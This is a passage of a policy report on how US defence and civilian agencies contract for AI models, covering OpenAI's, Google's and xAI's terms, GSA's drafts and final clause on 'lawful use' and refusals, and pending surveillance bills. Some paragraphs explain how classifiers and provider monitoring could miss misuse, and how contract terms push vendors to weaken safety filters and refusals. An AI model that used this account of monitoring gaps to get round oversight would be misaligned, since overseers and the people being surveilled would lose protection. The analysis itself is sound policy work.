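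The word "lawful" also leaves the government to decide what the law means, sometimes in secret. For nearly a decade the NSA collected records of almost every American phone call under a statute that allowed it to demand records "relevant" to an investigation. The government had privately concluded that practically all of them were. People who challenge secret surveillance often fail because they cannot prove it affected them, which is why the Supreme Court dismissed a suit by Amnesty International and others in 2013.

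The ACLU and CDT wrote to support one side of a lawsuit, and they chose examples that make the law look weak. Their evidence shows how much the law depends on disclosure. A federal appeals court held that the statute did not authorise the phone records programme, and Congress ended bulk collection under that law in 2015, but only after Edward Snowden, a contractor, broke secrecy rules to reveal the programme in 2013.

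### The government's reply

The Department, which had already called mass surveillance of Americans illegal, argues that existing law is the proper limit. On this view, Congress writes the rules, courts interpret them, and companies should not add their own.

The government has a strong case that the law, rather than a supplier's policy, should set the limits on use. A company can quickly change its usage policy, be sold, or drop a restriction to win a contract, and voters have no say in these decisions. A statute binds every supplier and stays in force when a company's management changes. Agencies also have internal rules that go beyond the statutes, such as the approval the Defense Intelligence Agency required before searches of American locations.

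The position is weaker on what the law currently covers. If it is legal to buy location data on a whole city, saying that mass surveillance is illegal does not reassure residents, because the Department may not count the purchase as mass surveillance. Internal rules can also lose their effect without anyone changing them. Five approvals in two and a half years suggest that officials used the location database sparingly, but analysis was slow then. A model that finishes three weeks of work in an afternoon gives them reason to request approval more often.

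Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance also had a gap. The ACLU and CDT cite a press report that the company did not object to the use of Claude on information collected under FISA, which may include messages obtained under Section 702. In the Toledo example, the ban might have covered the first three steps but allowed the fourth.

### What OpenAI's wording forbids

OpenAI announced its agreement with the Department late on 27 February, hours after Hegseth said he would exclude Anthropic. The next day it published excerpts from the agreement and said its technology would not be used to carry out mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also asked the Department to offer every AI company the same terms.

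The excerpts offered less protection than that list suggested. They let the Department use the model for "all lawful purposes", and most of the limits that followed referred to existing law. After criticism, OpenAI announced stronger wording on 2 March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

| OpenAI's published wording, summarised | What it forbids that the law does not |
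|---|---|
| **First version, 28 February** | |
| Use for all lawful purposes | Nothing |
| No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with the listed laws and orders | Probably nothing, because the listed laws and orders decide which monitoring is allowed |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or Department policy requires human control | Nothing at present, but it may prevent later loosening |
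| No domestic law enforcement except as the law permits | Nothing |
| **Added on 2 March** | |
| No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals | Unclear, because the sentence begins "consistent with applicable laws" |
| That ban covers deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data | Use of bought location or browsing data to follow Americans |
| No use by the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, without a change to the contract | Any use by those agencies, however lawful |

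The weapons clause depends on the Department's own directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve every shot. A contract that bans autonomous weapons only where policy requires human control bans few of them. OpenAI said the agreement refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so the Department could not loosen the limit by rewriting the directive. OpenAI published only excerpts, so outsiders cannot check whether the full contract says this. If it does, the clause is an improvement on an ordinary "any lawful use" term.

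The clause on commercial data is the most valuable part of the amendment. The government could argue that "consistent with applicable laws" permits any legal surveillance. But the agencies consider buying data legal, so under that reading the clause would prohibit nothing, and courts generally try to give every part of a contract some effect. The analyst in the Toledo example would be deliberately tracking people with bought data, so the clause should prohibit this.

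The words "intentionally" and "persons" also narrow the protection. The ACLU and CDT describe how officials have used language similar to "intentionally" to excuse the collection of Americans' data. If the Department bought a worldwide dataset to follow foreigners and found Americans in it, it could say that it had not intended to watch them. In surveillance law, a "US person" is generally a citizen or permanent resident, so a student on a visa or an immigrant without papers in the same Toledo hall could have no protection from the clause. The Privacy Act has the same gap.

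OpenAI relied on technical safeguards as well as the wording. It said it would:

- run the model only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones;
- keep control of its own safety software, including classifiers that detect forbidden uses;
- have OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances involved;
- supply no version of the model without its safety training.

These measures address the problem Judge Lin found in Anthropic's arrangement, where the company could not see how its model was used after handing it over. Cleared staff who work with the system have some chance of noticing misuse, and a classifier can block requests that a contract can only prohibit. OpenAI also said it could end the contract if the Department broke its terms.

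A classifier would have difficulty detecting the Toledo request, though, because "Match these addresses to names" is an ordinary instruction and the software would need information about where the addresses came from. The excerpts also don't specify what would happen if OpenAI's software refused something the Department considered lawful. The Department had just excluded a supplier partly because a model might not perform as needed, so OpenAI would have reason to adjust the software rather than refuse again.

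Excluding the intelligence agencies removes the customers with the most sensitive data. It is also easier to check than a ban on a type of surveillance, because an auditor only needs to know which agencies have accounts. But Army and Navy units that gather intelligence may not count as agencies, so the exclusion may not cover them. It also does not cover ICE and the FBI, which are outside the Department and buy OpenAI's models on separate terms.

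### xAI, Google and the others

xAI accepted the Department's standard with less public argument. Axios reported on 23 February, before Anthropic's deadline, that the company had agreed to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems for all lawful purposes. xAI has not published contract wording comparable to OpenAI's. Its general usage policy forbids violating people's privacy, but that adds little where the government believes its surveillance is legal.

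Google followed in April, according to The Information, a technology news site. Its agreement reportedly allowed classified use for "any lawful government purpose". The parties also stated that the system was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google accepted that it had no right to veto lawful operational decisions and agreed to help adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

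A statement of what a product is "not intended for" does not clearly bind the customer. Google would have trouble suing over a breach, particularly after giving up any say in lawful operations. OpenAI said it kept control of its safety software, but Google reportedly promised to change its own on request.

In May the Department announced agreements with a wider group of companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, to use their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". By then it could move work between several suppliers, so a refusal by any one of them would disrupt the military less. A company seeking a stricter limit would also be competing with companies that had not asked for one.

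### The March draft for civilian agencies

GSA published a draft contract clause on 6 March 2026, in the week the Department formally excluded Anthropic. The law firm Baker Botts says the clause would turn the Department's demand on one company into a standard term for all AI vendors. GSA intended it for the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalogue of commercial products, which agencies use to order goods ranging from furniture to software.

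Three parts of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would together have made it harder for a company to enforce its usage policy. The contractor would have had to license the AI system to the government "for any lawful Government purpose". The system could not have refused to answer on the basis of the contractor's or model maker's "discretionary policies". The clause would also have prevailed over any company terms that conflicted with it.

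GSA catalogue contracts typically include the contractor's commercial licence, with a standard correction for anything that conflicts with federal law, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. The March draft did not mention the commercial licence.

Suppose a small firm sells ICE a search tool built on Claude. An analyst asks the tool where a man named in a tip is likely to be on Tuesday, and a filter blocks the request because Anthropic forbids tracking people without consent. Under the March draft, the block would have put the firm in breach, because the draft made the contractor responsible for its supplier's compliance. Anthropic might not have known that the firm had a government customer.

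The draft did not require anyone to retrain a model, so a company would have had to remove a filter outside the model but could have kept a refusal that came from training. The analyst would have seen the same refusal in both cases, and a contracting officer might not have been able to tell whether the filter or the training had caused it.

Some refusals also protect accuracy. Baker Botts points out that the draft required truthful answers and banned policy-based refusals, even though companies make models decline some questions because the models cannot answer them reliably. A contractor who removed those refusals to comply with the ban could have violated the truthfulness requirement.

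The firm also warned that false claims of compliance might expose contractors to triple damages under the False Claims Act, which lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf. A contractor facing that risk would have wanted to remove any safeguard that might look like a discretionary policy.

The draft's one exception was that an agency and a contractor could agree to change the licence for a particular order, so a health agency could have accepted tighter limits than ICE. But an agency that wanted the broad licence had no reason to negotiate. GSA's definition of "Government" also covered every entity entitled to buy through GSA, which includes state and local governments for some purchases, so a county sheriff could have received the same licence as a federal agency.

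### The June retreat

Contractors objected, and GSA extended the two-week comment period to 3 April. On 17 June it published a new version in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice, *General Services Administration Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), invited comments until 3 August.

GSA had dropped both the licence for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the new licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in the particular contract or order, and only the commercially available features needed to do that work. An agency that bought a model to translate letters would have had no right under the licence to use it to find people.

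This applies something close to purpose limitation to software. Agencies must again state a purpose in writing, which the $1 licences of 2025 had let them skip. But a broadly worded order, such as one for "general productivity", would let them skip it again.

GSA kept the rule that the clause overrides a company's conflicting terms, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). It also now required contractors to "ensure" that their models followed the administration's "unbiased AI principles", whereas the March draft had asked for commercial efforts. Pullin and colleagues warned that this could matter for models with built-in safety rules, because a refusal on a political subject might look like bias. They advised companies to record lawful government questions that their models declined.

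The new version also passed obligations along the supply chain. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) point out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these would reach model developers with no government contract. That could help a provider learn that an agency was using its model, because the contractor would need the provider to sign a confirmation that it met the requirements.

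### The text in force since October

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts, and GSA can withdraw it without asking Congress.

| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
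| When it applies | Any AI a contractor supplies or uses for the contract | When a language model processes government data, with exceptions | When the government buys a product with a language model as a material feature |
| Conflict with the company's terms | The clause prevails | The clause prevails | The clause prevails |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | Must "ensure" it | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
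| Suspension by the government | Until the company fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |
| Notice of weaker safety guardrails | Within seven days | Same, if the change raises safety concerns | Within seven days |

Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* confirms that the final clause takes precedence over conflicting policies, terms of service and click-through agreements, so a usage policy applies only where it does not conflict with the clause. Will's FedScoop report on the final changes does not mention any return of the March licence or the ban on refusals. The licence probably still covers only the work an agency has ordered.

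If so, much depends on how the agency words its order. Suppose ICE orders an assistant "to summarise tips", and an analyst uses it to predict where a man will be on Tuesday. That use is outside the order, so the provider's rule against tracking does not conflict with anything the government bought. But if ICE orders a tool "to locate people subject to removal", tracking is the purpose of the contract, and the provider's rule would conflict with the licence and could be overridden. A provider that wants to keep the rule would have to read the order and refuse it, but resellers often handle the orders.

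The final clause makes breaches harder for a provider to detect. It protects "government usage context", meaning records of use that reveal how the government works or support conclusions about its nonpublic activities. Hosting, support and security companies may access government data only as needed to perform the contract. The government has a good reason for these rules, because a list of an agency's prompts could reveal an investigation. But the same list would also show a provider that an analyst was tracking someone. Monitoring for breaches of a usage policy is not obviously necessary to perform the contract, so a cautious provider may decide not to do it.

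Reactions were mostly favourable. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT called the final text a significant improvement on the drafts, but thought its wording on objectivity still gave officials some room to coerce a vendor. The clause lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, feared that officials could use this to reject companies over content they disliked. These concerns matter in practice because the government can suspend a model at any time, so an agency can stop using a product without proving that the provider's safety rule breaks the clause.

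The published licence for civilian agencies is thus narrower than the one the military has sought. One company can sell the same model under both arrangements, and the broader one applies to military work, which the public can see least.

### Limits in statute

Only Congress can set a limit that binds every provider and every agency. Members have proposed several limits, but most deal with only one part of the problem.

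| Proposal | What it would limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act | Police and intelligence agencies buying data they would need a court order to demand | The House passed it in April 2024, by 219 votes to 199; the Senate did not vote |
| Warrant rule for Section 702 | Searches for Americans in messages collected from foreigners | Failed in the House in April 2024, on a tie of 212 to 212 |
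| AI Guardrails Act | Military use of AI for mass domestic surveillance, killing without human authorisation and nuclear launches | Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced it in March 2026 |

The ban on buying data would do the most to change what "lawful" means in an AI contract. It would stop the Toledo analyst at the first step whichever company's model she used, and no provider would have to detect anything. It would also cover ICE and the FBI, whereas Slotkin's bill would cover only the Department of War. Opponents argue that it would be odd to forbid police to buy information that advertisers and foreign governments can buy. That is a reason to regulate the brokers as well, but police, unlike advertisers, can arrest people.

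Slotkin's bill would put into law roughly the two limits over which Anthropic lost its military business. It would also remove the government's main objection to those limits, since elected legislators would have set them. A ban on mass surveillance would still need to define the term carefully, because the Department already says it has no interest in mass surveillance. If Congress left the term undefined, government lawyers would decide in secret what it covered, much as they did with "relevant".

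The defence authorisation act is the usual route for limits on the military, because Congress passes one every year. So far Congress has mostly used it to ask for information or state a policy. The fiscal 2025 act requires regular reports on the approval of lethal autonomous weapons and states that AI should not weaken human control over nuclear weapons. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 act deals with AI suppliers and covers the security of source code, model weights and training methods, according to Baker Botts. None of these provisions prohibits any kind of surveillance.

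The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its supporters must introduce it again.
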